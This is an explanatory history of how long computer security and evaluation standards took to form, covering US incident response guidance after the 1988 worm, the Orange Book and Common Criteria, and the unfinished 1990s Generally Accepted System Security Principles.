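# How long security and evaluation standards take to form in computing

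## What counts as a generally accepted standard, and how is the delay measured?

A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Computing relies on thousands of them. Some specify the format in which two machines exchange data. Others cover security, such as how to encrypt a file, what to do after a break-in, or how an examiner should decide whether an operating system keeps one user's files away from another.

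Researchers and officials began asking for agreed computer security standards in the late 1960s, when many users came to share one computer, and the standards often followed ten or more years after the request. This history matters again because developers replace their most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier AI, within months, and the tests for those models become outdated about as quickly. Past standards can partly show whether anyone can write and revise standards at that pace, but the answer depends on how one measures the lag, meaning the time between a public call for a standard and a specified later step.

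### Kinds of standard, and who can make them binding

Coiera (2023), a health informatics researcher, defines a standard in *The Standard Problem* as a shared model of how to interact that the parties agree on in advance. Coiera treats it as a trade in which each party gives up some freedom of design in exchange for easier cooperation.

"Generally accepted" can mean two things. The committee that drafted a standard may have reached consensus, which means that it has dealt with the substantial objections, though not every member need agree. Or most of the people the standard was written for may follow it. The second test is stricter and more useful for a history of delays, because a standard can have full committee consensus and hardly any users.

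Documents loosely called standards also differ in how much an outsider can check. A principle, such as "least privilege" (the rule that users should have only the access their jobs require), is a broad statement of good practice with no method for checking compliance. Guidance adds a method but leaves the choice to the reader. For example, *Establishing a Computer Security Incident Response Capability* (Wack, 1991) advises US agencies to give their response teams a written charter and an operations handbook, but does not prescribe a single best structure because agencies differ so much.

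A baseline is the minimum set of specific measures that everyone in a defined group must or should meet. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how federal agencies are run, has kept one for federal computer systems since 1985. The version in OMB's *Management of Federal Information Resources* (1996) required agencies to review the security controls of each system at least every three years, which an auditor can verify from a file. Evaluation criteria are written requirements that an examiner uses to judge a product or system, often in graded classes. The US Defense Department's criteria of the 1980s had classes such as C2, B1 and B2.

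Titles are a poor guide to what counts as a generally accepted standard. *Computers at Risk* (National Research Council, 1991) called for a body of "Generally Accepted System Security Principles" and in the same sentence described them as a set of requirements guidelines.

Any of the four kinds can be a performance standard, which states the result to achieve, or a specification standard, which states the exact means. The federal Data Encryption Standard was a specification standard because it gave the algorithm itself. OMB's 1996 rule on security incidents was closer to a performance standard, since it required agencies to have a capability to help users when an incident occurred but didn't specify the form of that capability.

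Publishing these documents does not make them binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes standards and guidelines for US federal systems. The Secretary of Commerce can make them mandatory, and OMB can direct federal agencies through its circulars. According to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standards and guidelines do not apply to systems that handle national security information unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. A separate Committee on National Security Systems writes rules for those systems and can require compliance.

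Private firms may use NIST's guidelines or ignore them. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Security*, an early-2000s survey of federal law, found that the federal government did not in general regulate the security of private systems, with exceptions for financial and medical information. Where regulators don't require a rating, a large buyer can do so by refusing to purchase products that lack it. Evaluation criteria often get their force this way.

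Three standards bodies matter besides NIST. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies that drafts standards in committees and puts them through a fixed series of ballots. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is open to anyone and writes the protocols that carry internet traffic. CEN-CENELEC joins two European committees, one of them for electrotechnical work. Among other standards, it drafts the harmonised standards that the European Commission requests. EU law presumes that anyone who follows a harmonised standard complies with the part of the law it covers.

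### From a call to a habit

A standard passes through up to five steps that leave a date behind:

1. **A public call.** Someone asks, in a dated document, for a standard that does not yet exist.
2. **A first draft.** A body releases text for comment.
3. **Publication.** The body issues a final version.
4. **A requirement.** A law, a government order or a contract obliges a defined group to comply.
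5. **Wide use.** Most of that group does what the document describes.

Standards bodies describe their own work in more detail, but they cover a shorter period. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, from a British information service, lists six stages common to most of them: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and maintenance and review. The list starts when a body receives a proposal, so it leaves out the time people had already spent asking for a standard. It also leaves out when the standard becomes a legal requirement or comes into use. A body can therefore truthfully report that a standard took three years when the people who wanted it waited ten.

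The steps also don't always come in order. People may adopt a practice before anyone writes it down, and a government may require one years before good instructions exist. Both happened with incident response, the work of detecting a break-in or a virus, containing it and restoring the systems.

### A worked case: incident response in US agencies

On 2 November 1988, a self-copying program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, began to spread between computers on the early internet. Six days later, more than 75 researchers and administrators met to review what had happened. The chronology in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) confirms the date, starting at 5 p.m. on 2 November, although the title page dates the attack to 3 November.

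The participants had cleared most machines within 48 hours, but they had communicated poorly. One warning posted from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT. Staff at Los Alamos received conflicting accounts of the available fixes and could not tell which to trust. At the meeting, the participants agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations, including a central coordination centre, a rapid-response team, and standard procedures for checking that a software patch was genuine.

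In a letter of 20 December 1988, the Secretary of Defense asked the Commerce Secretary to help set up a coordination centre quickly (Department of Defense, 1988). *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended an interagency group to act as a focal point for internet security.

Response teams were in place before NIST published guidance. The Defense Department's research agency funded the first, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, before the end of 1988. The Department of Energy funded its own in 1989, and in 1990 NIST and several teams formed a forum for sharing information. NIST published Wack's guide as Special Publication (SP) 800-3 in November 1991, but agencies were not required to follow it.

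The requirement took longer. In September 1991 the National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board, a federal panel led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, asked NIST to find out informally which agencies had organised response teams. NIST found only the Carnegie Mellon team and eleven similar centres in the Energy Department, NASA and the military services. Ware wrote to OMB on 7 January 1992, urging it to cover computer emergencies in the "forthcoming revision" of its security rules. In its reply of 6 February, reprinted in the board's *1991 Annual Report* (1992), OMB said it had sent Wack's guide to senior officials, had asked them to consider setting up such programmes, and would give "great weight" to the idea of an explicit requirement.

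The revision came four years later. OMB proposed it on 3 April 1995 and issued it on 8 February 1996. By then, OMB's joint report with NIST and the National Security Agency and a White House review of government had both recommended changes to the same rules. The revision required each agency to ensure that every general support system, such as an office network or a data centre, had an incident response capability.

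That is the best date for the first government-wide requirement, since OMB, in its 1992 letter, treated an explicit rule as still to come. The date is open to dispute because agencies already had a duty to plan for contingencies, which could be read broadly to cover viruses. Congress put the requirement into law in October 2000 with the Government Information Security Reform Act, which OMB described to agencies as essentially codifying the existing rules.

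"How long did it take?" therefore has at least these answers:

| Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 2 November 1988 | First funded response team, 1988 | Under 2 months |
| Worm, 2 November 1988 | SP 800-3, November 1991 | 3 years |
| SP 800-3, November 1991 | OMB requirement, 8 February 1996 | 4 years 3 months |
| Worm, 2 November 1988 | OMB requirement, 8 February 1996 | 7 years 3 months |
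| Worm, 2 November 1988 | Statute, 30 October 2000 | 12 years |
| Worm, 2 November 1988 | SP 800-61, 16 January 2004 | 15 years 2 months |

SP 800-61 was the replacement for Wack's guide. Grance, Kent and Kim (2004), in *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, covered the whole process from preparation to lessons learned, with specific advice on five common types of incident. NIST has revised it three times since:

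| Edition | Published | Gap since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-3 | November 1991 | |
| SP 800-61 | 16 January 2004 | 12 years 2 months |
| Revision 1 | 7 March 2008 | 4 years 2 months |
| Revision 2 | 6 August 2012 | 4 years 5 months |
| Revision 3 | 3 April 2025 | 12 years 8 months |

The average gap between versions is eight years and four months, but it is a poor summary because every actual gap differs from it by more than three and a half years. It is also easy to miss a revision. Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of NIST slides, lists versions from 1991, 2004, 2012 and 2025 but omits the revision by Scarfone, Grance and Masone (2008). From that list, NIST appears to have left the text unchanged for eight and a half years after 2004, although it had reissued the guide halfway through.

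Most of the time between versions of NIST's incident handling guide passed without a public draft, though NIST may have been working on the next version internally. NIST took comments on the first version, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2003), from 15 September to 15 October 2003 and published the final text three months later. It published a draft of revision 2 in January 2012 and the final text in August. Revision 3 took exactly a year to go from draft to final text, from 3 April 2024 to 3 April 2025.

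Standards bodies generally review their standards at least every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub. Two of the four gaps are within that limit, and the other two are more than double it. The comparison is a little unfair to NIST, because a committee can meet the deadline by reviewing a standard and leaving it unchanged. But the 2012 text did become outdated. Nelson and colleagues recall that when NIST wrote it, incidents were fairly rare and recovery usually took a day or two, whereas by 2025 recovery often took weeks or months.

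According to revision 3, the details of technique now change too often for one static publication to hold them, so NIST moved its links to further resources to a website that it can update without issuing a new version. Anyone who dates future revisions by edition number alone will miss those updates. By May 2026, thirteen months after revision 3, Nelson was already asking which example incidents might justify new guidance for AI, which attackers can target and both attackers and defenders can use.

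It is hardest to date the point at which a standard comes into wide use. GAO examined a sample of incidents at 24 major agencies from fiscal year 2012, sixteen years after OMB's requirement, and found that the agencies did not consistently show that they were responding effectively. They had not completely documented their actions in about 65 percent of cases (plus or minus seven points), according to the Benton Institute's *Agencies Need to Improve Cyber Incident Response Practices*. Incomplete records don't prove that the responses were poor, and they imply that the agencies had some kind of response process. Whether incident response was in wide use by 2012 depends on whether wide use means having a response capability or following the full practice that NIST describes. Coiera expects this ambiguity everywhere, since organisations often adopt only the parts of a standard that seem relevant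 to them.

### Two ways the numbers mislead

Failed efforts leave few records. The delay is easy to measure for NIST's guides because they survived and each edition names the one it replaced. Participants at the 1988 meeting also asked for an emergency broadcast network, a bank of telephone lines that would play recorded status reports if the internet went down. They wanted legal protection for people who issue a faulty fix in good faith, too. Neither request produced a series of dated editions like NIST's.

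Histories that include only finished standards will tend to make the process look faster and more likely to succeed than it was. Suppose four groups call for a standard, and three of them get one after three, five and seven years while the fourth never does. The average wait among the successes is five years. The median for all four, counting the failure as longer than any success, is six years, and their average can't be calculated because the fourth group's wait has no end. There may be a smaller bias the other way, since people forget calls that a committee answered within months.

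The other problem is that historians usually choose the "first call" in hindsight. Participants in the 1988 meeting were already comparing the worm with a German hacker's intrusion in 1986, when system operators who were told of the break-in refused to believe it. The worm is still a natural starting point because so much followed from it. But the participants asked for a centre, a team and a way to authenticate patches, not a handbook on incident response, and a reader would need to know what NIST later published to see those requests as a call for SP 800-61.

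The measured delay depends a good deal on the starting point. OMB's requirement of February 1996 came about ten years after the 1986 intrusion, seven years and three months after the worm, six years and eight months after GAO's June 1989 report, and four years and one month after Ware's letter. The delay is shortest from Ware's letter, the only one of the four starting points that included a request for what OMB eventually did.

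## How long did the first criteria for evaluating secure computers take?

The US Defense Department published the first evaluation criteria for secure computers on 15 August 1983, thirteen and a half years after a task force warned it that no computer of the day could safely both hold secrets and serve users who were not cleared to see them. Not all of that time went into developing criteria, which the task force had not asked for. The department spent most of the 1970s paying contractors to design secure systems. Once it decided to grade commercial products instead, it went from a first proposal to a finished book in under four years.

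### Trying to build a secure system, 1967 to 1976

The security problem came from time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Until then, military sites had protected secrets by locking the computer in a vault and running one job at a time. At a conference in spring 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, argued that an operating system must treat every user's program as hostile and that some authority must approve the system before use. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history that draws on interviews with participants, describes a case that worried the Department of Defense that year. A defence contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on a computer it was using for a classified aircraft project, and the department found it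 had no policy for this.

In October 1967 the Defense Science Board set up a task force under Willis Ware of RAND. The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is dated 11 February 1970. By its own account the report held "no information not available in a well stocked technical library", but the Defense Department classified it Confidential because readers might mistake it for official policy. The classification kept it within the national security community. RAND published a later edition, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1979), nine years and eight months after the original.

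The task force concluded that existing technology could not protect classified files from uncleared users of the same machine, and that ordinary commercial software would not supply the missing controls. This was a problem for the Air Force's Military Airlift Command. Most of its cargo flights were unclassified but a few were secret, and it wanted to handle them all on one mainframe shared by cleared and uncleared users.

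Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division thought the Ware panel had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. He commissioned a second panel, led by Anderson, which met from February to September 1972. Its October report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), estimated that the lack of secure systems cost $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research programme.

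The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach a file or a device. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Schell called the software that did this job a security kernel.

The Air Force then tried, in Project Guardian, to restructure Multics around such a kernel. MIT and its partners had designed Multics, a time-sharing system, with security as a goal. Schell pieced together money from the Air Force, Honeywell and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Lipner (2015) writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and that headquarters never fully supported the project. The funding collapsed in 1976, when the redesign had barely begun.

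### From building systems to grading them

Stephen Walker, who ran computer security research at ARPA from 1974, kept some of the work going. By the late 1970s the agency was funding the development of at least four secure operating systems, nearly all by government contractors. After Walker moved to the office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, the Defense Department changed its strategy: computer makers would build security into the products they already sold, and the government would test them against published criteria for free.

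Lipner could not establish exactly when or why Walker changed course. Ware (1997), in *New vistas on info-system security*, gives a financial explanation. Industry would not invest in secure software because it saw no commercial demand, and the government thought it couldn't afford special systems.

Walker asked MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, to turn earlier workshop ideas about measuring security into a scheme. On 25 October 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE proposed seven levels of protection, numbered 0 to 6. Level 6 required mathematical analysis of the compiled program and the hardware it ran on, which Nibaldi expected to remain out of reach throughout the 1980s.

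The department also needed somewhere to put the evaluators. Walker favoured the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, because NSA was used to giving contractors secret instructions and this job required persuading firms openly. In August 1980 Walker explained the plan to NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, who pounded the desk and threatened to go to the President to stop it. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that Inman and Walker's boss had already agreed privately to place the centre inside NSA. It opened there in 1981, with Schell as deputy director.

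According to *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist, the first draft was released on 24 May 1982 and the final version was planned for that October. Comments filled file drawers, and some vendors lobbied for wording that would give their products a better rating. Another draft followed in November 1982 and two more in January 1983. The final text, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, came out ten months late and is usually called the Orange Book, after its cover.

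The Orange Book then had to become a Defense Department standard. Agencies objected that it would stifle research or did not fit their own secrecy rules, and more than one wanted it to be optional. The department approved it on 26 December 1985. MacKenzie and Pottinger treat that edition as definitive and the 1983 text as a final draft. Measuring to the 1985 edition adds two years and four months to any lag that ends with the Orange Book.

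| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Ware task force set up, October 1967 | Its report, February 1970 | 2 years 4 months |
| Ware report, February 1970 | Anderson report, October 1972 | 2 years 8 months |
| Anderson report, October 1972 | Project Guardian cancelled, 1976 | About 4 years |
| Project Guardian cancelled, 1976 | Nibaldi's criteria, October 1979 | About 3 years |
| Nibaldi's criteria, October 1979 | First public draft, May 1982 | 2 years 7 months |
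| First public draft, May 1982 | Orange Book, August 1983 | 1 year 3 months |
| Orange Book, August 1983 | Defense Department standard, December 1985 | 2 years 4 months |
| Orange Book, August 1983 | Common Criteria, 1999 | About 16 years |

If a call has to be public to count, the Anderson report is a better starting point than the Ware report, since the Air Force cleared it for open distribution. The Orange Book came ten years and ten months after the Anderson report and about sixteen years after Peters's speech. Neither Peters nor Anderson's panel asked for a graded list of product ratings, however. The panel expected research to produce a specification that the government would put out to tender.

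### What the classes required

The Orange Book sorted systems by two kinds of access control. Under discretionary control, the owner of a file decides who else may use it. Under mandatory control, the system gives every file a classification label and every user a clearance, and the file's owner can't override the access limits these set.

The mandatory rules came from a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE developed for the Air Force from 1972. The model gives each program and file a level, from unclassified up to top secret. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's, a rule known as "no read up". If a program can read one file and write to another, the second file's level must be at least as high as the first's, which is "no write down". The second rule guards against a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job while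 secretly copying classified data into a file that anyone can open. Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every change obeys the rules.

The book had four divisions, from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection), and each class included the requirements of the classes below it. The May 1982 draft gave an example system for most of the classes. The table sets those examples beside the number of evaluations that each class attracted, from Lipner's count of completed evaluations:

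| Class | Main addition | Example in 1982 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | A record of what each individual user does | RACF, an IBM add-on | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory control | A modified Honeywell GCOS | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory control over everything users can reach; checks for hidden leaks | Multics | 6 |
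| B3 | A true reference monitor | The Multics that Project Guardian never finished | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design fits the security model | Honeywell's SCOMP | 4 |

The "hidden leaks" at B2 are covert channels. For example, a program with access to top secret data might signal ones and zeros to an uncleared program by opening and closing a file visible to both. Developers could not remove every channel without badly slowing the computer, so they aimed to keep the rate of leakage low.

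The drafters disagreed about whether to use an ordered scale of classes. A MITRE report by Anne-Marie Claybrook proposed letting developers choose from lists the requirements that suited their product's use. Schell argued that procurement officers needed a short scale because they knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare security designs. Schell's view prevailed, so each class combined security functions, such as labels, with assurance, meaning the evidence that those functions work as intended.

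### What evaluation produced

The centre's staff expected vendors to enter at C2, move quickly to B1 (which they nicknamed "mandatory access control training wheels"), and then do the serious work at B2 and above. By 1990, twelve C2 evaluations were complete, and three products had passed at B1, one of them twice. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, and one secure network product had passed at B2 or higher.

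The market for the higher classes was tiny. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP. Digital Equipment began planning an A1 kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype by 1984, but did not begin full field tests until late 1989. By then customers were moving from time-sharing to workstations, and the kernel did not support Ethernet, the standard way to wire computers together. Lipner, who managed the project, cancelled it in 1990 because too few people would buy the kernel. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, buyers chose cheaper and newer ones, and the smaller market raised the unit price again.

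Government purchasing did not help much. Schaefer recalls a procurement officer who refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system because only Multics could qualify, which would have made the tender anticompetitive. Other buyers demanded A1 where B1 would have been enough. One wanted A2, a class the drafters had removed from the criteria because nobody could yet meet it.

The centre then tried to create demand for systems at the bottom of the scale. In 1987, about four years after the Orange Book, an interagency committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Agencies met the requirement largely by default, because most vendors sent their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation and a government customer could hardly buy a commercial system that had not gone through one.

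Lipner judges that the initiative worked, and the totals support him. Vendors completed 20 evaluations of all kinds from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998. But the increase came after the date in the slogan. Vendors completed only three C2 evaluations from 1991 to 1993, then 17 in the next five years. The totals also count new versions of the same product, especially at B1. Some of the twelve evaluations at B2 and above after 1990 were also repeats, since Lipner reports no new projects at that level.

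A rating could also be limited to a configuration that few people would want. In 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger.

### How the requirements grew

Vendors who had helped shape the criteria found that they had misunderstood the text, and IBM was among the first. The 1982 draft had cited IBM's RACF, which controls access to files on IBM mainframes, as an example of C2. In 1984 the centre gave RACF a C1, the only one it ever awarded, while a competitor's product, ACF2, passed at C2.

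Insiders remember the reason differently. Lipner recalls discussion that RACF could leave data from deleted files in new ones. Schaefer, who presented the certificate to IBM, says that RACF allowed customers to turn off the audit log. In both accounts, IBM was trying to avoid slowing down its customers' computers.

Later disputes were about less obvious points. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", such as files. The authors thought this requirement was clear, but other people carried out the evaluations, and the later drafts no longer included the example systems. Evaluators and vendors had to settle whether a channel that passes messages between two programs was a named object, and whether the rules applied to an operator standing in the machine room.

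In 1985 the centre's staff opened an online forum for such questions, and by 2000 it had more than 2,500 entries. In March 1988 one contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

Evaluators treated their rulings as case law. Each ruling took weeks to years of proposal, comment and revision, and by Schaefer's account the rulings always seemed to add requirements, which people at the centre called "criteria creep". The book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, for example, but by the mid-1980s evaluators demanded much more, and vendors hired staff to write documents that their own engineers did not use. Some vendors abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited for a decision.

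The published text stayed the same after August 1983 because the centre's managers refused to revise it, fearing that changes would delay its approval as a department-wide standard. Schaefer found it painful to defend criteria that the staff already knew were flawed.

### The case that the criteria fixed on the wrong model

Ware came to think that the criteria had the wrong starting point. The people in the drafting workshops were mostly computer scientists and researchers with defence funding, and almost nobody came from commercial users or the civilian agencies. They assumed a well-funded foreign enemy, cleared staff and a large standalone computer. Businesses worried more about dishonest employees, daily mistakes and the accuracy of their records, and they wanted protection at an acceptable cost.

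The National Research Council made a similar criticism in 1991. A computer built to keep a company's accounts accurate might earn no Orange Book rating, however well it did so. None of the computers the centre had rated included network software in the evaluated version. Many owners would connect them to networks, which voided the evaluation.

Mandatory control, central to the upper classes, was also hard to use. Schaefer had seen this in the late 1960s with ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the Pentagon used for classified databases. ADEPT-50 gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and only people who could already read all of those files could open the new one. Users kept creating files that they couldn't reopen. In a later Naval Research Laboratory trial, an email system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable.

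A program that prints documents at every level has to break the Bell-LaPadula model's "no write down" rule, so designers exempted "trusted" programs, which weakened the model's guarantee. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to any request by downgrading every file and user to the lowest level. He argued that Bell and LaPadula's theorem held for this plainly insecure system, though researchers dispute whether that refutes the model.

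In the drafters' defence, the research community had largely agreed by the late 1970s on the problem, the model and the route to a solution. Schaefer also argues that vendors would not build secure systems without a published standard to aim at, so the centre could not have waited beyond the 1980s. But the ADEPT-50 experience was available before anyone wrote the criteria, and a revision could have addressed some later problems, such as the missing network software. Freezing the text seems to have done more harm than publishing it in 1983.

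### The Common Criteria and the 2014 decision

The centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so other governments wrote their own criteria. Canada began in August 1988 and had a first version by May 1989. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands issued a joint set, known as ITSEC, on 28 June 1991. A company selling on both sides of the Atlantic then had to have its products evaluated twice.

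In February 1993 the ITSEC countries, Canada and the United States agreed to merge their criteria. According to Ware, the drafting group had a mandate only to harmonise the existing documents, not to add new kinds of safeguard, so the merged version kept many assumptions from the 1970s. The draft circulating in 1997 ran to about 800 pages. Lipner dates the signing of the result, the Common Criteria, to 1999, about six years after the agreement.

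The Common Criteria dropped Schell's ladder and let vendors combine security functions with a level of assurance more or less as they chose, much as Claybrook had proposed. The National Research Council had also favoured a move in that direction. Schaefer thinks the change was a mistake, because even sophisticated buyers struggle to compare many slightly different profiles.

Evaluation under the new rules was at first much like the old kind, with long design documents and frequent interpretations. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. By 2005 some national schemes were questioning the process. On 17 March 2014 the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, announced that the security benefit of broad evaluations of operating systems did not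 justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features against narrow requirements. The United States thus gave up the Orange Book's main purpose thirty years and seven months after the book was published.

NIAP has revised the narrower document, its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems*, fairly often. The revision history in the 2022 edition lists a major rewrite on 14 August 2015 and four further versions by 27 September 2022, at intervals of seven months to three years and five months.

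### Did the Orange Book do more harm than good?

Lipner, who also served on Anderson's panel and reviewed the Orange Book, concludes that the harm seems to outweigh the good. Researchers and vendors spent years on mandatory controls that few customers wanted and on documentation useful only to the evaluators. Government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. Lipner allows that long-term cooperation between countries on evaluation might eventually shift the balance.

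The best argument in the criteria's favor is that most major vendors sought the C2 rating for their operating systems, and the features it required, such as individual logins and audit records, are now common. On this view, the criteria set a minimum standard for commercial products even though they failed to produce many high-security ones. Ware credits them with improving software engineering and drawing attention to computer security, and calls them a "forcing function" for the field.

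Schaefer blames the execution more than the idea. The authors left terms undefined and never asked procurement officers to review the wording, and slow, cautious evaluations drove vendors away. Schaefer still prefers the seven classes to what replaced them and regrets that almost nobody sells a system as strong as the old B2 Multics. MacKenzie and Pottinger put more weight on the market and the spread of networks, which broke up the agreement the book depended on.

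These accounts are compatible on the upper classes, where 15 evaluations in 15 years is a poor return. The value of C2 is less certain. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added logins and audit records anyway as more people came to share computers. Evaluated products also did no better under attack, which suggests that the C2 minimum guaranteed certain features more than it guaranteed security.

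## What became of the 1990 call for generally accepted security principles?

Nobody finished the Generally Accepted System Security Principles that the US National Research Council called for in December 1990. An industry committee worked on them for about twelve years, under three successive names, then let them lapse. The federal government set detailed minimum security requirements for its own systems in March 2006, but only after Congress ordered NIST to write them.

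### What the Council asked for

The National Research Council, which ran studies for the US national academies, released *Computers at Risk* in December 1990, though the printed book is dated 1991. Its study committee found that the Defense Department had set out its requirements for keeping secrets, but that the government had written no equivalent for system owners who cared more about tracing an action to an individual, splitting a sensitive task between two employees, or recovering after a failure.

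The committee's first recommendation was to fill this gap with a set of Generally Accepted System Security Principles (GSSP). It believed some security features and practices were so widely useful that any system doing significant work should have them. The drafters could start from existing material such as the Orange Book and add to it as research progressed. The National Research Council also hoped the principles would help reconcile American evaluation criteria with those European governments were writing.

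A new private body, the Information Security Foundation, would keep the principles up to date, evaluate products against them, publish the results and track security incidents. So the GSSP would have worked much like evaluation criteria.

The National Research Council wanted vendors to share the foundation's governing board with users and government, but not to control it. Subscriptions and evaluation fees would pay for most of the work, and a charter from Congress would give the foundation standing. The committee had considered and rejected existing bodies. NIST lacked the money and the mandate, and had agreed not to compete with the Orange Book evaluations. The NSA's evaluation centre had just shrunk to a small office that dealt with product developers.

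### Three precedents and a missing ingredient

In an appendix, the committee looked at how three other fields had acquired their rules.

American towns and cities enforce building codes taken from model codes, which are written by a few competing associations of enforcement officers. Ideally, a code would require the walls of a house to hold back a fire until the occupants have escaped. Nobody can test that without a real fire, so code writers instead require materials that resist a given temperature for a given number of minutes. Many inspectors can't test that either, so they press for something they can check by looking, such as a double layer of three-quarter-inch sheetrock. Each restatement makes the rule easier to enforce but harder to adapt to a better material.

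The National Research Council concluded that performance standards can evolve faster than specification standards but are harder to evaluate, and that any real set of standards mixes the two. It also concluded that competing codes and scattered enforcement hold technology back.

Underwriters Laboratories began because insurers could not rate the hazards of electric lighting. It writes safety standards, tests equipment against them and lets products that pass carry its mark. No federal law required the testing, but manufacturers paid for it because the mark helped sales. The government came to recognise the laboratory's work. The committee took this as evidence that evaluation can start privately, without a legal mandate.

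The name comes from accounting. After the stock market crash of 1929, the government set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the late 1930s the accountants' professional institute formed a part-time volunteer board to write accounting standards before the SEC did. That board could not keep up with the markets of the 1960s, and in the early 1970s the profession replaced it with a full-time body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The SEC recognises FASB's standards, known as generally accepted accounting principles, as authoritative, so companies that raise money in regulated markets have to use them.

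The committee concluded from this history that standards need a forcing function both at the start and in the long run. For accountants, it was the threat that government would do the job for them. The standard-setter also needs a fair procedure and some independence from the people who pay for it. That independence was awkward for FASB, which had to ask for contributions from companies that its standards sometimes annoyed. Even with a regulator overseeing the profession, accountants took about ten years after the crash to form a part-time board and more than forty to form a full-time one.

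The committee warned against relying too heavily on the comparison. Computer security had no organised profession with privileges to lose, far less money was directly at stake, and there was no triggering disaster or standing threat of regulation. The committee was writing two years after the worm of November 1988, which it evidently did not consider a sufficient trigger. It suggested that a liability crisis for system vendors might serve instead.

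In one sentence of the report's appendix, the committee estimated that major innovations in both building codes and computer security had typically taken some ten years to go from concept to general acceptance. It listed no cases, and its estimate covered innovations rather than documents. The reference monitor only partly fits the estimate, since it reached the Orange Book in just under eleven years but never became generally accepted. The ten-year figure is best taken as a rough guide to ideas that succeed.

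### What happened to the foundation

Nobody seems to have set up the foundation as the committee described it. The National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board, the federal panel led by Willis Ware, listed it in its 1992 work plan only as a development to monitor.

In July 1996, five years and seven months after the recommendation, a White House advisory group made a similar proposal. The group was the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), whose members come from telecommunications and computer companies. According to NSTAC's *Information Systems Security Board* (1996), the private sector still had no focal point for information security of the kind the Council had called for. A task force had surveyed companies, universities and agencies and found that the government or its contractors were carrying out many of the necessary functions, but not for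 private firms.

The task force had studied FASB and proposed a similar structure. A foundation with twelve trustees would appoint a board of seven full-time experts, who would cut all ties with their former employers. The board would endorse standards, maintain a set of security principles, and license laboratories and auditors to award its logo and ratings.

On 13 December 1996 the task force met interested companies at a Washington law firm. A lawyer first reminded them not to discuss competitive conditions, because of antitrust law. According to *Information Systems Security Board* (1997), a note posted to a mailing list, government officials supported the idea but wanted industry to lead while they took "a back seat". This was nearly the opposite of the SEC's role in accounting.

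NSTAC's members voted to recommend that the President endorse the plan. An exploratory committee, made up mostly of companies outside NSTAC, met regularly for the next year. According to NSTAC's *Information Infrastructure Group Report* (1997), the committee had drafted its final report and expected to complete it by the end of 1997. There is no sign that the board was ever created.

The International Information Security Foundation existed for a time and took charge of the principles. It appears to have had no congressional charter and no programme for evaluating products.

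### The principles without the foundation

Drafting began in mid-1992, about eighteen months after the Council's recommendation. The Information Systems Security Association (ISSA), a professional body for security practitioners, sponsored the drafting committee, and Will Ozier chaired it.

The committee released a first draft for comment, ISSA's *Exposure Draft of the Generally Accepted System Security Principles (GSSP)* (1994). It defined the principles as the consensus "at a particular time" on what security professionals should do and what products should provide. Under that definition, someone had to keep revising the text, a job the Council had meant for a funded foundation.

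The draft went to more than 4,000 people, and a working group dealt with the comments one by one. According to Appleyard, Burns and Harvey's *GSSP Exposure Draft 2.0*, on 13 October 1995, four years and ten months after the Council's request, the committee voted to release the second draft for further comment. By June 1999 the committee had changed the abbreviation to GASSP and written two layers of principles, but it was still working on the detailed layer.

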